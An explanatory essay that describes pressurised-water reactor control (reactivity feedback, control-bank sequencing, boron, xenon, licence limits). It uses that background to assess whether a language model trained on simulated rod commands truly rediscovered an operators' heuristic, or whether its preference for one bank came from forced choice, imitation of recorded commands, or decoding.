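# Whether learned control policies rediscover operators' rules of thumb, and what such agreement shows about domain knowledge

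## The question, and how operators control power in a pressurised-water reactor

A control policy is a rule, such as a thermostat's, that maps what a controller observes, together with its goal, to an action. Nuclear reactor operators follow a long one, partly written down and partly learned over years of shifts. Researchers now train computer programs to acquire policies from data, and some of these programs end up acting much as experienced people do. Their builders may then conclude that the programs have learned how the system works, since they act like people who know it. In one recent example, a language model learned to move control rods in a simulated reactor, and the developers say that it "rediscovered" an operators' heuristic.

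Whether the conclusion follows matters because a controller that has learned how a reactor responds should still work when the reactor changes, while one that has learned only what operators usually do may fail. The two can look identical until the reactor changes.

A heuristic here is a rule of thumb that skilled operators follow because it usually works. Operators also follow written procedures and work within limits that engineers have built into the plant. Only the heuristic is a sign of experience, because a novice would follow the procedures too, and the built-in limits apply whoever is on shift. All three look alike to an observer, because in each case an operator moves a lever to move the rods.

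What agreement shows also depends on how the policy was trained. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded actions, so if the records come from expert operators, some agreement with them is expected. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, without showing it which action to take. Agreement is more interesting in that case, although the people who wrote the reward and the simulator may have built human choices into both.

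The builders hope to find structural knowledge, which is information about how a system responds to actions, held in a way that lets behaviour change correctly when the system or the situation changes. The usual alternative is a surface regularity, a pattern in the training data that gives the right action there but does not reflect why the action works. For example, a driver who always brakes at a certain lamp post before a bend will brake in the right place on dry days but too late on ice.

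### Weighing agreement as evidence

Agreement is the share of situations in which the learned policy and the human rule choose the same action, or the same kind of action. Counting the same kind of action gives higher numbers, since "move some rods in" is easier to match than "move this bank in by six steps". A high share is not enough to show strong evidence, because the strength of the evidence also depends on a comparison that the share leaves out.

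Write A for the observed agreement, S for the hypothesis that the policy holds structural knowledge, and R for some rival explanation. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of S over R after seeing A = odds before × P(A|S) / P(A|R).

Agreement can support S only through the ratio on the right, so even if agreement is likely under S, it must also be unlikely under R.

Suppose the reactor's coolant is too hot and the controller can only move the rods. This is a forced choice, because inserting the rods is the only useful action and any competent controller would take it. If a policy with structural knowledge inserts them 98% of the time, and a policy that has merely learned "hot means in" does so 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. Someone who began at even odds and saw the policy insert the rods should now put the chance that it has structural knowledge at 51%.

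Suppose researchers halve the effect of each step of rod movement in the simulated core, let the controller observe the new response, and ask for the same temperature change as before. An operator who understood the change would move the rods about twice as far. Say a policy with structural knowledge does this 80% of the time, and a policy that has stored the old number of steps does it 5% of the time. The doubled movement is then 16 times as likely under structural knowledge, so if the two explanations started out equally likely, observing it raises the probability of structural knowledge to 94%. This is an altered-system test, which changes the system or the starting state so that the rival explanations imply different actions.

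The numbers are invented, but two consequences hold generally. First, in the forced choice, a failure would be stronger evidence than a success. The chance of failing is 2% under S and 5% under R, a ratio of 0.4, so a failure would lower the probability of S from 50% to 29%. Second, repeated agreement adds less evidence than it seems to. A hundred independent agreements, each with a likelihood ratio of about 1.03, would multiply to about 22, but the agreements would not be independent. A policy that has learned "hot means in" will insert the rods in every hot case, so after the first few agreements the rest are nearly certain under either hypothesis.

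In practice, the hard part is estimating P(A|R), because each of the many possible rivals needs its own estimate. For a reactor, this requires knowing what besides an expert's judgement could produce the same rod movements, such as the physics of the core, the wiring of the rod drives or the terms of the licence.

### Reactivity and the feedback that steadies power

A pressurised-water reactor heats water in its core under enough pressure to keep it liquid. The hot water flows through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives a turbine. The heat comes from fission, in which a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, splits, and releases more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei.

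Engineers track this chain reaction with the multiplication factor k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. At k = 1 the reactor is critical and power holds steady. Reactivity measures the distance from that point:

ρ = (k − 1) / k.

A common unit of reactivity is the pcm, one hundred-thousandth, so a core with k = 1.001 has a reactivity of about 100 pcm. The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training text on one manufacturer's reactors, puts the lifetime of prompt neutrons, those that appear at the moment of fission, at about a ten-thousandth of a second. If all neutrons were prompt, a core at k = 1.001 would go through ten thousand generations in one second, and its power would rise 22,000-fold. Control is possible because about 0.7% of the neutrons from uranium-235 arrive late, some 13 seconds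 after the fission on average. These delayed neutrons lengthen the mean generation time to about a tenth of a second, so at the same k power rises by about 1% a second.

Temperature also helps operators a great deal. When fuel heats up, its uranium-238 captures more neutrons without splitting, which always lowers reactivity, almost at once. The water slows neutrons to the speeds at which they split uranium-235 most readily. Warmer water is less dense and slows fewer of them, which normally lowers reactivity as well.

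Because of the feedback from the water, reactor power follows the turbine. The NRC works through an example in which turbine load drops from 60% to 50% with no rod movement or other control action. The turbine takes less steam, so the steam generators remove less heat and the coolant warms. The example assumes that each degree Fahrenheit of warming removes 20 pcm of reactivity, and that each percentage point of lost power restores 10 pcm as the fuel cools. Each degree of warming therefore lowers power by two points, where the two effects cancel and the reactor is critical again. After five degrees, power has reached 50% and heat produced equals heat removed, so the warming stops and the coolant stays 5°F hotter than before.

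During normal operation, the turbine sets the reactor's power and the rods set the coolant temperature. If operators withdraw rods and leave the turbine alone, power rises for a while and warms the coolant. The warmer coolant then brings power back down to its original level, and the reactor settles there at a higher temperature.

Operators dissolve boron, a strong neutron absorber, in the coolant. When borated water warms and expands, some of the boron leaves the core with it, which adds reactivity and works against the feedback. According to the NRC's figures, one degree of warming at 500°F removes 17 pcm of reactivity with no boron in the water, but only 8 pcm at 500 parts per million. Above about 1,400 parts per million, warming the water adds reactivity. The fuel effect is stronger and still keeps the core stable. But the boron concentration falls over the months between refuellings,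 which changes how the plant responds, so a numerical rule learned in one month can be wrong in another.

### Rods, boron and xenon

Control rods absorb neutrons and enter the core from the top. A control bank is a group of rods that move together, and Westinghouse plants have four, lettered A to D. Other groups of rods, called shutdown banks, stay fully withdrawn during operation, ready to drop into the core.

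A bank's differential rod worth is the change in reactivity for each step it moves. It is small when the bank is almost fully in or almost fully out, and largest near the middle, where there are more neutrons to absorb. The peak is at about 40% withdrawn on the typical curve that the NRC prints. Adding up the worth of each step from the bottom gives an S-shaped curve of the bank's total effect at each height.

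The usual textbook idealisation shows how strong the effect is. If neutron density follows half a sine wave from the bottom of the core to the top, worth per step follows the square of that wave, and the share of a bank's total worth gained by withdrawing it a fraction x of its travel is

x − sin(2πx) / 2π.

Withdrawing the bank from 0 to 10% of its travel gives about 0.6% of its worth, while withdrawing it from 45% to 55% gives about 20%, some thirty times as much. Real cores are lopsided, as the NRC's peak at 40% shows, but a controller that learned a fixed number of steps per degree from mid-range movements alone would still be badly wrong near the top.

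Rods act quickly but unevenly. A partly inserted bank suppresses fission in the upper part of the core, so the lower part produces a larger share of the power. Boron acts slowly, but it spreads through all the water and suppresses fission everywhere, so it largely preserves the shape of the power distribution. Operators raise the boron concentration by injecting boric acid into the coolant and lower it by adding unborated water, which they call dilution. They gradually remove boron over a cycle to compensate for fuel burnup.

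The third thing operators have to account for is xenon-135, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons extremely strongly. About 95% of it comes from the decay of iodine-135, which has a half-life of 6.6 hours. Xenon disappears through its own decay (half-life 9.1 hours) and by capturing neutrons. After a cut in power, the iodine already in the core keeps turning into xenon at the old rate, but there are fewer neutrons to burn the xenon off, so it builds up for some hours. Then the supply of iodine runs down and xenon declines, settling after about two days at a lower level than before the cut. After a complete shutdown, xenon peaks at eight or nine hours.

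The right correction for a power cut made at noon therefore changes direction during the evening and changes again later. No instrument reading at noon shows this, so an operator has to know it or have a calculation that includes it.

### How a Westinghouse-type plant uses them

Above about 15% turbine load, operators normally leave rod movement to an automatic system, which moves only the control banks. The system derives a reference temperature from the steam pressure at the turbine, which indicates load, and compares it with the highest measured average temperature of the coolant. According to the NRC manual's chapter on rod control, the sign of the difference determines which way the rods move, and its size determines how fast. The reference temperature rises with load, so the plant runs hotter at high power by design.

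The banks move in a preset order. On withdrawal, A goes first, then B, C and D, and each starts before the one before it has finished. In an example from the standard licence text for Westinghouse plants, D starts to move when C reaches step 118 of 231. That text appears, with markups by a joint group of plant owners, in the Technical Specifications Task Force's *Clarification of Rod Position Requirements* (2014). The stated purpose of the overlap is to make reactivity change at a more uniform rate and to keep peaks in local power acceptable.

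Setting the banks about half their travel apart nearly removes the S-curve that makes a single bank awkward to steer. In the sine-wave idealisation, two equal banks half a stroke apart have worths per step that follow sin² and cos², which add up to a constant. Real banks differ in worth and real cores do not follow a sine wave exactly, so the cancellation is only approximate. Still, a controller that acts through this sequencing benefits from a good part of a reactor physicist's understanding, and could do so without representing anything about rod worth.

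Safety analysis determines how far the control banks may be inserted. When the reactor trips, every rod falls into the core, and together they must absorb enough neutrons to shut it down and keep it shut down, even if the most effective rod sticks. Rods that are already partly inserted can add less absorption during a trip. The insertion limits therefore keep each bank above a minimum height, which increases with power because a hotter core gains more reactivity as it cools. The limits also cap the damage if a mechanism fails and ejects a rod, since ejecting a barely inserted rod adds little reactivity. If a bank goes below its limit, operators have one hour to confirm the shutdown margin or start adding boron, and two hours to bring the bank back within its limit, either by raising the rods or by lowering power, which lowers the limit. If they miss those deadlines, they have six more hours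 to make the reactor subcritical.

In practice the control banks sit much higher than the limits require because of the vertical shape of the power distribution. Operators track this shape with the axial flux difference, which is the power in the top half of the core minus the power in the bottom half, as a percentage of full power. Dividing the difference by the current power gives the axial offset. At full power, a core producing 48% in the top half and 52% in the bottom has a difference and an offset of −4%. If the difference is allowed to vary by five points, the offset can vary by five points at full power and ten at half power.

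Čalič, Žerovnik and Snoj, in *Simulation of Load Following Operation with a PWR reactor* (2022), explain why the distribution of power along the core's height shifts when power drops. Water gets hotter and less dense as it rises through the core, which reduces fission in the upper half. At lower power the water heats up less, so fission in the upper half recovers and the power distribution shifts upwards. Xenon then amplifies the shift, because it initially builds up less where more neutrons are burning it off. The extra fission in the upper half also produces more iodine, which decays into xenon over some hours and pushes the power distribution towards the bottom, where the same process starts again. Towards the end of a fuel cycle these swings can grow instead of dying out.

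As a safeguard, operators keep the axial difference in a narrow band around the value it would have at full power with steady xenon and all rods out. According to the NRC manual's chapter on plant operations, they therefore keep the control rods nearly fully withdrawn during power operation, except in short transients, and use boron to offset the reactivity effects of power changes. Because boron acts slowly, operators cannot sustain changes faster than 1% to 2% of power a minute and stay within the band.

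### One power reduction, step by step

The reduction from 60% to 50% proceeds differently when operators and the automatic system hold the coolant at its programmed temperature. The NRC manual describes a power decrease only as the reverse of an increase, so the following sequence reverses its account of an increase. It uses the coefficients from the earlier example and assumes that the programmed temperature is 3°F lower at the lower load.

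1. Operators estimate the reactivity that the change will release. Ten points less power means cooler fuel and 100 pcm more reactivity. Coolant that is 3°F cooler adds another 60. Rods and boron must absorb 160 pcm between them, and xenon will shift the balance afterwards.
2. They pick a rate that suits the turbine, the fuel and the grid dispatcher, and enter the lower load. The turbine's governor valves begin to close.
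3. The turbine now draws less heat than the reactor makes. The coolant starts to warm, and reactor power starts to fall by itself.
4. The reference temperature falls with the load while the actual temperature is rising. The automatic system detects the gap and steps bank D into the core, which brings the temperature back down towards the programme.
5. Operators add boric acid. As the boron takes over the absorbing, the automatic system withdraws bank D again, which keeps it clear of its insertion limit and stops it from pushing the power distribution too far down.
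6. The plant settles at 50%. Heat produced equals heat removed, net reactivity is zero and the coolant is at its new programmed temperature.
7. Xenon builds up over the following hours, and operators dilute the boron to make room for it. When xenon declines they add boron back. This goes on for about two days.

Inserting bank D in step 4 absorbs reactivity and, because the rods enter from the top, also counters the upward shift that a power reduction causes. An observer who saw only the rod movement could not tell which effect an operator intended, or whether an operator was involved.

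Čalič and colleagues simulated a larger manoeuvre for the reactor at Krško in Slovenia. Power drops from 100% to 50% between six in the morning and noon, then returns to 100% by six in the evening, to make room for solar and wind. The next day has a shallower dip, to 75%. Their software adjusts boron and the position of bank D, leaves the other three control banks in place, and keeps the axial difference within ±5% throughout. The plotted position of bank D stays between 190 and 230 steps, while boron varies between roughly 1,670 and 1,760 parts per million. If full withdrawal at Krško is close to the 231 steps of the standard text, bank D stays in the flat upper end of its S-curve, where the idealised formula gives the whole 40-step range about 3% of the bank's total reactivity worth. Because these are calculations rather than records of what Krško's operators did, they show that the method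 is feasible but give little evidence of operators' habits.

### Where each practice comes from

Some of the sequence above looks like operator skill but is built into the rod control circuits. The best description of these circuits is in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis for the San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (1982), which covers an older, unusual Californian unit with two control banks where a more typical plant has four. Rods within a group moved simultaneously because they shared a circuit, and a device called the master cycler kept the groups of a bank within one step of each other. Thumbwheel switches set the step at which the second bank joined the first, although this plant did not normally use overlap and moved its banks one after the other. The order of the banks was fixed unless an operator turned a switch to move a single bank by hand.

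The licence prohibits much of what the switch allows. For the standard Westinghouse plant, it limits bank sequence, overlap and insertion, and an operator who moved banks singly at power could soon breach those limits. At some plants the axial band is also part of the licence. One set of technical specifications published by the NRC provides for alarms when the difference leaves its band, and for hourly and later half-hourly logging when the alarms are out of service. At other plants, the licence sets wide limits and management imposes a tighter band.

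| Practice | What fixes it | Room for a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rods in a group step together | Hardware | Practically none in normal operation |
| Rods move in when coolant is too hot, faster for a larger error | Hardware, in automatic mode | Operators can switch to manual |
| Banks move in order, with overlap | Hardware, backed by the licence | A switch can select one bank, within licence limits |
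| Banks stay above a minimum height | Licence | Two hours to restore the limit |
| Axial difference stays within outer limits | Licence | Little |
| Axial difference stays within a tighter band | Licence at some plants, procedure at others | Depends on the plant |
| Rods stay near the top and boron handles slow changes | Procedure, following from the tight band | Short transients |
| Rate of a power change | Procedure and equipment limits | Any slower rate |
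| When to add or dilute boron, how much, and how far ahead of xenon | Judgement, with the help of calculation | Considerable |

Operators' heuristics are mostly in the last two rows. A calculation gives the boron change needed for a new power level and the xenon to expect. Operators must still decide whether to start early, how much to rely on the rods in the meantime, and how close to the edge of the band they are comfortable going. The table's boundaries are not rigid, because a plant can write a good heuristic into its procedures for novices to follow too, and designers can build it into the next rod controller.

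This sorting bears on P(A|R). Agreement about anything in the upper rows has a ratio near 1, provided the learned controller acts through the same hardware or under the same limits, because the plant would produce it under almost any competent policy. If a simulator lets a program move each bank separately, the choice of bank is open, and a preference needs some explanation, though not necessarily an expert's. Agreement about the timing of boron before a xenon peak could be much stronger evidence, if nobody had supplied the timing in the training data.

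The frequent use of bank D needs careful interpretation. At full power, three of the four control banks are normally near the top, and only D moves regularly. The licence requires operators to test that rods can move, typically every 92 days, by shifting each one at least ten steps. According to the Technical Specifications Task Force, that test may be the only movement in an entire fuel cycle for every bank except D. Bank D would therefore account for nearly all rod movements at such a plant, even if no operator had an opinion about which bank was best.

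## Why a language model preferred one control bank

Lee, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) make the claim of rediscovery in *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Nuclear Reactor Control*. They trained a small language model to write rod commands for a simulated pressurised-water reactor with two control banks. Every run starts with Bank 1 fully withdrawn, at step 180, and Bank 2 partly inserted, at step 100. The model writes one command per run, giving a position, start time and speed first for Bank 1 and then for Bank 2. In the training records, 30% of commands moved Bank 1 alone, 30% moved Bank 2 alone, 30% moved both at the same time and 10% moved both at different times. The model trained on 100,000 such records moved Bank 2 alone in 76% of its 2,000 test runs.

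Because the records were balanced, Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned on its own which bank to use. They write that operators also prefer to move the most effective bank, which from this start is Bank 2, and call the match "strong evidence of learning domain-level structural knowledge". The match is strong evidence only if a model without such knowledge would be unlikely to show the same preference, but several features of the study make it fairly likely that such a model would.

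### The smallest model already preferred Bank 2

Lee and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 and 10,000 records.

| Training records | Runs that moved Bank 2 alone | Runs that ended within 5% of the target power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.05% | 36.9% |
| 10,000 | 71.25% | 83.9% |
| 100,000 | 76.1% | 97.4% |

One possible explanation is that a model learns from its data how likely each kind of command is to succeed, and shifts towards the commands that work as this estimate improves. The preference should then be weak in the smallest model and grow with the amount of data, but it was strongest in the smallest model, which missed most of its targets. That model moved Bank 2 alone in 1,561 runs, and 576 of them ended more than 10% away from the target.

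One could reply that a learner can pick up which control to use before learning how far to move it, as a new driver knows which pedal slows the car long before they can stop neatly at a line. But if so, the first thousand records were enough to produce the preference, and the other 99,000 produced most of the skill without adding to the preference. The largest model's high success rate would then be no evidence about where the preference came from.

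Lee and colleagues also test formally whether the model merely memorised its records, but the test has a related problem. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

D = Σ P(test) × ln[ P(test) / P(training) ],

where the sum runs over the four kinds of command. D is zero if the model uses each kind exactly as often as the records do. In one passage, Lee and colleagues give values of 0.18, 0.22 and 0.31 for the three models, and treat the rise as a sign of optimisation, since a model that memorises should move closer to its data as the data grow. In another passage they recompute D from the raw counts and get 0.54, 0.44 and 0.55. The published counts for the middle model (1,425 runs with Bank 2 alone, 452 with Bank 1 alone, 113 with both at once and 10 with both at different times) do give 0.44. The steady rise has therefore gone,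 and the revised version of the test only asks whether D is well above zero.

A high D does not mean that the model changed for the better, either. A model that always moved both banks at once would score ln(1/0.3), or 1.20, more than twice the largest model's score, even though this was the largest model's least reliable kind of command.

### The model learned to predict recorded commands

Lee and colleagues write that success in the simulator drove the policy, but the training they describe uses the standard objective for language models. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the token, a short piece of text, that comes next in the record. If a record reaches 80% power by inserting Bank 1 and the model proposes a Bank 2 movement that would also reach 80%, the proposal counts as an error in training because it differs from the record.

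In this report's terms, the model learned by imitation. The simulator produced the records beforehand and scored the model's commands afterwards. The paper describes no step that feeds those scores back into the model, and Lee and colleagues stress that they used no reinforcement learning. They define an "outcome" loss, which is 1 if a command misses the target band and 0 if it hits, but they use it to evaluate the finished model.

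Failed commands in the training data could still have taught the model which choices are risky, if something marked them as failures. Lee and colleagues describe the data as "success-conditioned" and "success-labeled", and mention no failed commands. They do not explain how they matched commands with targets. The simplest method would be to pick a command at random, run it, and record the resulting power as the target. Every record would then be a success, because the target would be whatever power the command produced. The paper lists a public code repository that includes the scripts for generating the data, which would show whether failed commands were included.

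If the data contain only successes, all four kinds of command always succeed in them, so the model had no way to learn that simultaneous movements are fragile. The researchers could see this fragility after training, when 52 of the largest model's 75 simultaneous commands missed the target by more than 5%.

Those 75 runs also bear on a stronger claim in the paper, that the model has a sense of risk and moves two banks only when simpler commands are not enough. The largest model succeeded in 1,947 of its 2,000 runs, so simultaneous commands account for 52 of its 53 failures. (Elsewhere Lee and colleagues report that Bank 2 alone was 99.5% reliable, which would imply about eight failures with that bank, so their figures do not fully agree.) They also report 100% success for power changes of 10% or more, so all 52 failures must have come from smaller changes, for which Bank 2 had 80 steps of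 room in one direction and 100 in the other. In these cases at least, the model used the riskiest kind of command where a simple one would very probably have worked.

Imitating the records can produce a kind of preference. Randomly chosen commands of one kind reach certain power levels more often than commands of another kind, so the mix of commands in the records depends on the target power level. A model that imitates the records well will reproduce that dependence, which for some targets looks like a strong preference for Bank 2.

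### Only Bank 2 can raise power

Bank 1 starts fully withdrawn, so it can only be inserted, which lowers power. The model therefore has to withdraw Bank 2 to reach any target above the starting power. It can also insert Bank 1, but then Bank 2 must add more reactivity than Bank 1 removes.

Lee and colleagues do not publish how many records of each kind raised power, but assumed shares can show how large the effect could be. If Bank 2's new position is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 180, then 80/180 of its movements, or 44%, are withdrawals. If, in addition, 10% of two-bank commands raise power, then increases from Bank 2 alone make up 0.30 × 0.44, or 13.3%, of all records, and increases from two-bank commands make up 0.40 × 0.10, or 4%. Bank 2 alone would therefore account for 0.133/0.173, or about 77%, of the records that raise power.

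| Kind of command | All records | Records that raise power (assumed) | Records that lower power (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 2 alone | 30% | 77% | 20% |
| Bank 1 alone | 30% | 0% | 36% |
| Both banks | 40% | 23% | 44% |

The 77% is close to the observed 76% partly by coincidence, because it depends on the assumptions. If 20% of two-bank commands raise power, the figure drops to 62.5%. When Lee and colleagues calibrated a hand-written rule for comparison, they moved Bank 2 between 25 steps in and 15 steps out. If the records cover the same range evenly, 37.5% of Bank 2's movements are withdrawals and the figure is 74%. Under all of these assumptions, moving Bank 2 alone accounts for most of the power increases, even though the dataset looks balanced overall.

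This does not explain the whole result. A model that faithfully imitates the records and samples its commands from the probabilities it has learned would use Bank 2 alone in 77% of increases and 20% of decreases. If the test had the same mix of targets as the training data, these would average to 30%, the overall share in the records. The KL result is evidence against such a model. It does not establish whether the test had a different mix of targets, the model chose its commands some other way, or training changed the policy.

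A different mix of targets probably cannot explain all of the model's preference for Bank 2. With the assumed shares, a faithful imitator would use Bank 2 alone 76% of the time only if about 98% of the test targets were increases. But the largest model moved Bank 1 alone in about a fifth of its runs, nearly always successfully, and moving Bank 1 alone can only lower power. If a fifth of the targets were decreases, the imitator would use Bank 2 alone about 66% of the time. Lee and colleagues say the sizes of the test changes were drawn from the training distribution, but they do not report the split between increases and decreases for either set.

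Lee and colleagues are less careful in the abstract, where they write that the model "autonomously rejects approximately 70% of the training distribution". The 70% appears to be all commands except those for Bank 2 alone. But commands for Bank 1 alone, which make up 30% of the training data, still account for about 20% of the largest model's runs, so the model hardly rejected them. It mainly dropped two-bank commands, which fell from 40% to about 4%. Forced choice does not explain that drop, since the records contain many two-bank commands that lower power.

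### How a probability becomes a command

A language model produces a probability for each possible next token, and a separate procedure, called decoding, uses these probabilities to choose the text. Decoding can draw each token at random according to its probability, or it can always take the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. The two methods can produce very different commands from the same model.

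If the records always give Bank 1's position as "180" when Bank 1 does not move, that value appears in the 30% of records that move Bank 2 alone. The other 70% are spread over as many as 180 other positions, an average of 0.4% each. Before taking the target into account, "180" would be about 77 times as likely as a typical alternative, and greedy decoding would choose it.

The target narrows the alternatives, but perhaps not enough to change the result. In the assumed example, 36% of the decreases move Bank 1 alone and 20% move Bank 2 alone. Suppose that, for any one target, the movements of Bank 1 alone are spread evenly over ten positions, with 3.6% at each. The 20% that leave Bank 1 in place all share the value "180", so "180" is still the most likely value for Bank 1 unless the two-bank commands are concentrated on another position. Once the model has written "180", it can only move Bank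 2. Greedy decoding therefore selects Bank 2 alone, even though moving Bank 1 alone is nearly twice as common in the records.

This would also explain why the two-bank commands nearly disappeared, since their positions are the most widely spread. It also fits the smallest model's behaviour, because a value that appears 300 times in 1,000 records is easier to learn than the right number of steps for each target.

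Bank 1's position comes first in every command, so the model determines whether Bank 1 moves before it writes anything about Bank 2. If Bank 2's numbers came first, the value for an unmoved Bank 2, presumably "100", would have the same advantage, and greedy decoding would tend to use Bank 1 alone for decreases, even though the reactor was unchanged.

The paper gives some support for the assumed encoding. Lee and colleagues compared the largest model's commands with records held out of training. When the recorded command moved only Bank 2, the model's average error in Bank 1's position was only 2.5 steps. The average error was 27 steps when the command moved only Bank 1, and 30 or more when it moved both banks. The small error for Bank 2 commands suggests that the records use a fixed value for Bank 1 when it does not move. The paper does not state that value or the start time and speed that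 go with it.

The paper also does not explain how the tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, handles numbers. If the tokeniser keeps "180" whole, the calculation above applies directly. If it splits numbers into digits, the first two digits "16" cover ten positions, 160 to 169, and their combined probability can exceed that of the single position that begins with "18". Greedy decoding would then move Bank 1 for some targets and Bank 2 for others, which resembles the observed mixture of 76% and 20%.

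The paper also does not establish the decoding method. Lee and colleagues write in the introduction that the model generates a command "by sampling from learned distributions", but they do not give the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Sampling at a low temperature behaves much like greedy decoding, so the decoding explanation is possible and has some indirect support. Anyone with the trained model could test it in an afternoon.

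### The reply: starting with the banks swapped

To test whether the fixed start might explain the preference, Lee and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 of the original records and 50,000 new ones in which Bank 1 started at 100 and Bank 2 at 180. This model also received the starting positions as input. They then ran it 2,000 times from each start, with the same distribution of target powers.

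| | Original start (Bank 2 partly inserted) | Mirrored start (Bank 1 partly inserted) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 alone | 18.4% | 41.4% |
| Bank 2 alone | 79.6% | 47.1% |
| Both at the same time | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| Both at different times | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Within 5% of target | 99.6% | 90.3% |
| Within 1% of target | 67.3% | 58.4% |

They conclude that the model follows a context-dependent rule of moving whichever bank is in the steep part of its worth curve. The experiment does rule out a model that uses Bank 2 regardless of where the banks start, and the shift is in the direction their rule predicts.

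However, the shift was smaller than the rule predicts. In the sine-wave idealisation, a bank at step 100 of 180 has 97% of its peak worth per step, and a fully withdrawn bank has almost none. A model that preferred the bank with more worth per step would use Bank 1 from the mirrored start about as often as it used Bank 2 from the original start. Instead, the model still most often moved Bank 2 alone, although Bank 2 was now fully withdrawn.

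A forced choice would also shift the model's preference in the same direction. Only Bank 2 can raise power from the original start, and only Bank 1 can from the mirrored start. Any model that meets its targets must therefore use Bank 1 much more often after the swap, whether or not it has learned anything about steepness.

Decreases are more informative, because either bank can produce them. Lee and colleagues do not report the choice of bank for decreases separately, but their totals limit what it could have been. From the mirrored start, the model moved Bank 2 alone in 942 runs, which can only lower power. Of the 2,000 mirrored runs, 194 missed the target by more than 5%. Even if all those misses were among the 942, about 750 targets, or 37% of the total, lay below the starting power or no more than about 5% above it.

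Suppose, for illustration, that half of the targets were decreases. Bank 2 alone would then have handled about 94% of the decreases from the mirrored start, where Bank 1 was the steep bank. From the original start, where Bank 2 was steep, Bank 1 alone could have handled at most 37% of the decreases, so most would have involved Bank 2. Across both starts, the model would be raising power with whichever bank can rise and lowering it mostly with Bank 2. The decoding explanation predicts something close to this, because Bank 1's numbers come first in the command from both starts.

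The mirrored runs also make it less likely that a different mix of targets explains the original result. If at least 37% of the targets were decreases, and the assumed shares are roughly right, a faithful imitator would have used Bank 2 alone in at most 56% of the runs from the original start. The main model did so in 76% of them, and the model trained on both starts in 80%. Something besides forced choice therefore contributed to the result, either the decoding or a real change of policy.

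Lee and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the geometry of the simulated core. The simulator models a quarter of the core and reflects it to fill in the rest. Because of where the rods sit, Bank 1 has six rod assemblies in the full core and Bank 2 has four. Each step of Bank 1 therefore has a larger effect, which makes fine control harder from the mirrored start. They think the model makes more simultaneous movements to compensate.

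This is a reasonable explanation of the lower success rate, but it fits the choice of bank less well. If the model chooses the more effective bank, Bank 1's extra assemblies should make it more likely to choose Bank 1. If it chooses the bank that gives gentler control, it should have favoured Bank 1 at the original start, where Bank 1 was at the flat end of its curve. Lee and colleagues describe the operators' preferred bank as the "most effective" one in some places and the "most controllable" one in others. At the mirrored start, these descriptions may refer to different banks. As for compensation, the training data as described gave the model no information about which commands were unreliable.

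The experiment is also weaker than a test on an altered system, because the model had trained on both starts, including 50,000 examples of what to do from the mirrored one. A model that had learned two separate sets of responses, and used the starting positions to choose between them, could produce the same results.

### Simple rules that also use Bank 2 first

For comparison, Lee and colleagues wrote two rules by hand. The simpler one moves Bank 2 by a distance proportional to the requested change in power:

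steps = K × (target power − initial power).

One rule uses a single constant, K, fitted to six trial movements of 10, 30 and 50 steps in each direction. If Bank 2 reaches the end of its travel, Bank 1 supplies the rest. This rule came within 5% of the target in 40.7% of runs. The other rule has six constants, for small, medium and large changes in each direction, and it succeeded in 75.8% of runs.

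Both rules use Bank 2 first because they were written to. They match the supposed heuristic more closely than the language model does, yet the first contains only one number about how the core responds and the second only six. A controller can evidently choose banks this way with very little knowledge. The choice of bank also doesn't determine a controller's accuracy, since the two rules choose the bank in the same way and their success rates differ by 35 percentage points.

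The language model learned a more accurate relation between distance and power than the six constants capture, at least for the single start on which it trained. The more elaborate rule succeeded every time in four of its six categories and at least 66% of the time in a fifth, but only 16.9% of the time for large decreases. The largest language model succeeded in all large changes. Lee and colleagues attribute the rule's failures to Bank 2 losing its effect when it is deep in the core. Another possible cause is that they fitted the constants to insertions of at most 25 steps, and a large decrease may need more. This difference in accuracy is the study's best evidence that the model learned about the core's response, but it is unrelated to which bank the model prefers.

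Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has a limited purpose. Their rules are far simpler than modern reactor controllers. The simulator also accepts only one command per run and gives no information about the plant until the run ends, so neither the rules nor the language model can correct an error during the run.

### Whether operators follow this heuristic

Lee and colleagues write that operators, as a rule of thumb, prefer to move the most effective bank, typically the one in the steepest part of its curve, and save coordinated movements of several banks for special situations. They cite no source for this.

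In documented practice, by contrast, a preset sequence determines which bank moves next in a standard Westinghouse plant, and its overlap means that two banks routinely move together. At high power, operators keep Bank D near the top of the core, where its worth per step is low. A rule that favoured the steepest part of the worth curve would push the bank deeper and distort the power distribution operators are trying to keep steady. The simulated task has no boron to handle slow changes, and its only aim is the final power.

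San Onofre's old Unit 1 is a closer match, since it also had two control banks. According to *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis for the San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station*, its automatic system withdrew Bank 1 completely before it moved Bank 2. During normal operation, Bank 1 could be fully out and Bank 2 partly in, as in the simulator's original start. Bank 2 would then always move next. The relays, counters and switches that selected the bank received no information about rod worth.

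The mirrored start, with Bank 2 fully out and Bank 1 partly in, does not occur in that sequence. The banks would be in the wrong order, and an operator could reach this state only by selecting banks individually. Operators have no established practice for this situation that the model could rediscover.

The agreement is therefore weaker than it looks. The language model and the plant often move the same partly inserted bank, but the plant is following a fixed sequence, chosen for reasons of power distribution and shutdown margin that the simulated task leaves out. Some operators may think in terms of steepness when they select a bank by hand. Interviews or control-room records could show this, but until someone produces them, the heuristic is the researchers' own description of what operators do.

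### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Lee and colleagues could resolve some of the uncertainty without new training. They could tabulate the choice of bank in their existing runs by the direction and size of the power change. They could also rerun the same models with random sampling at a temperature of 1, which draws each command with the probability the model assigns it. If decoding created the preference, the share of Bank 2 alone should fall towards 30% on targets like those in the training data. A hundred runs would be enough to tell 30% from 76%, since the sampling error would be under five percentage points.

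Retraining the model with Bank 2's numbers first would be another check that takes little computing, since training on the largest dataset took six hours on a single consumer graphics card. If the preference comes from reactor physics, it should remain when the order changes.

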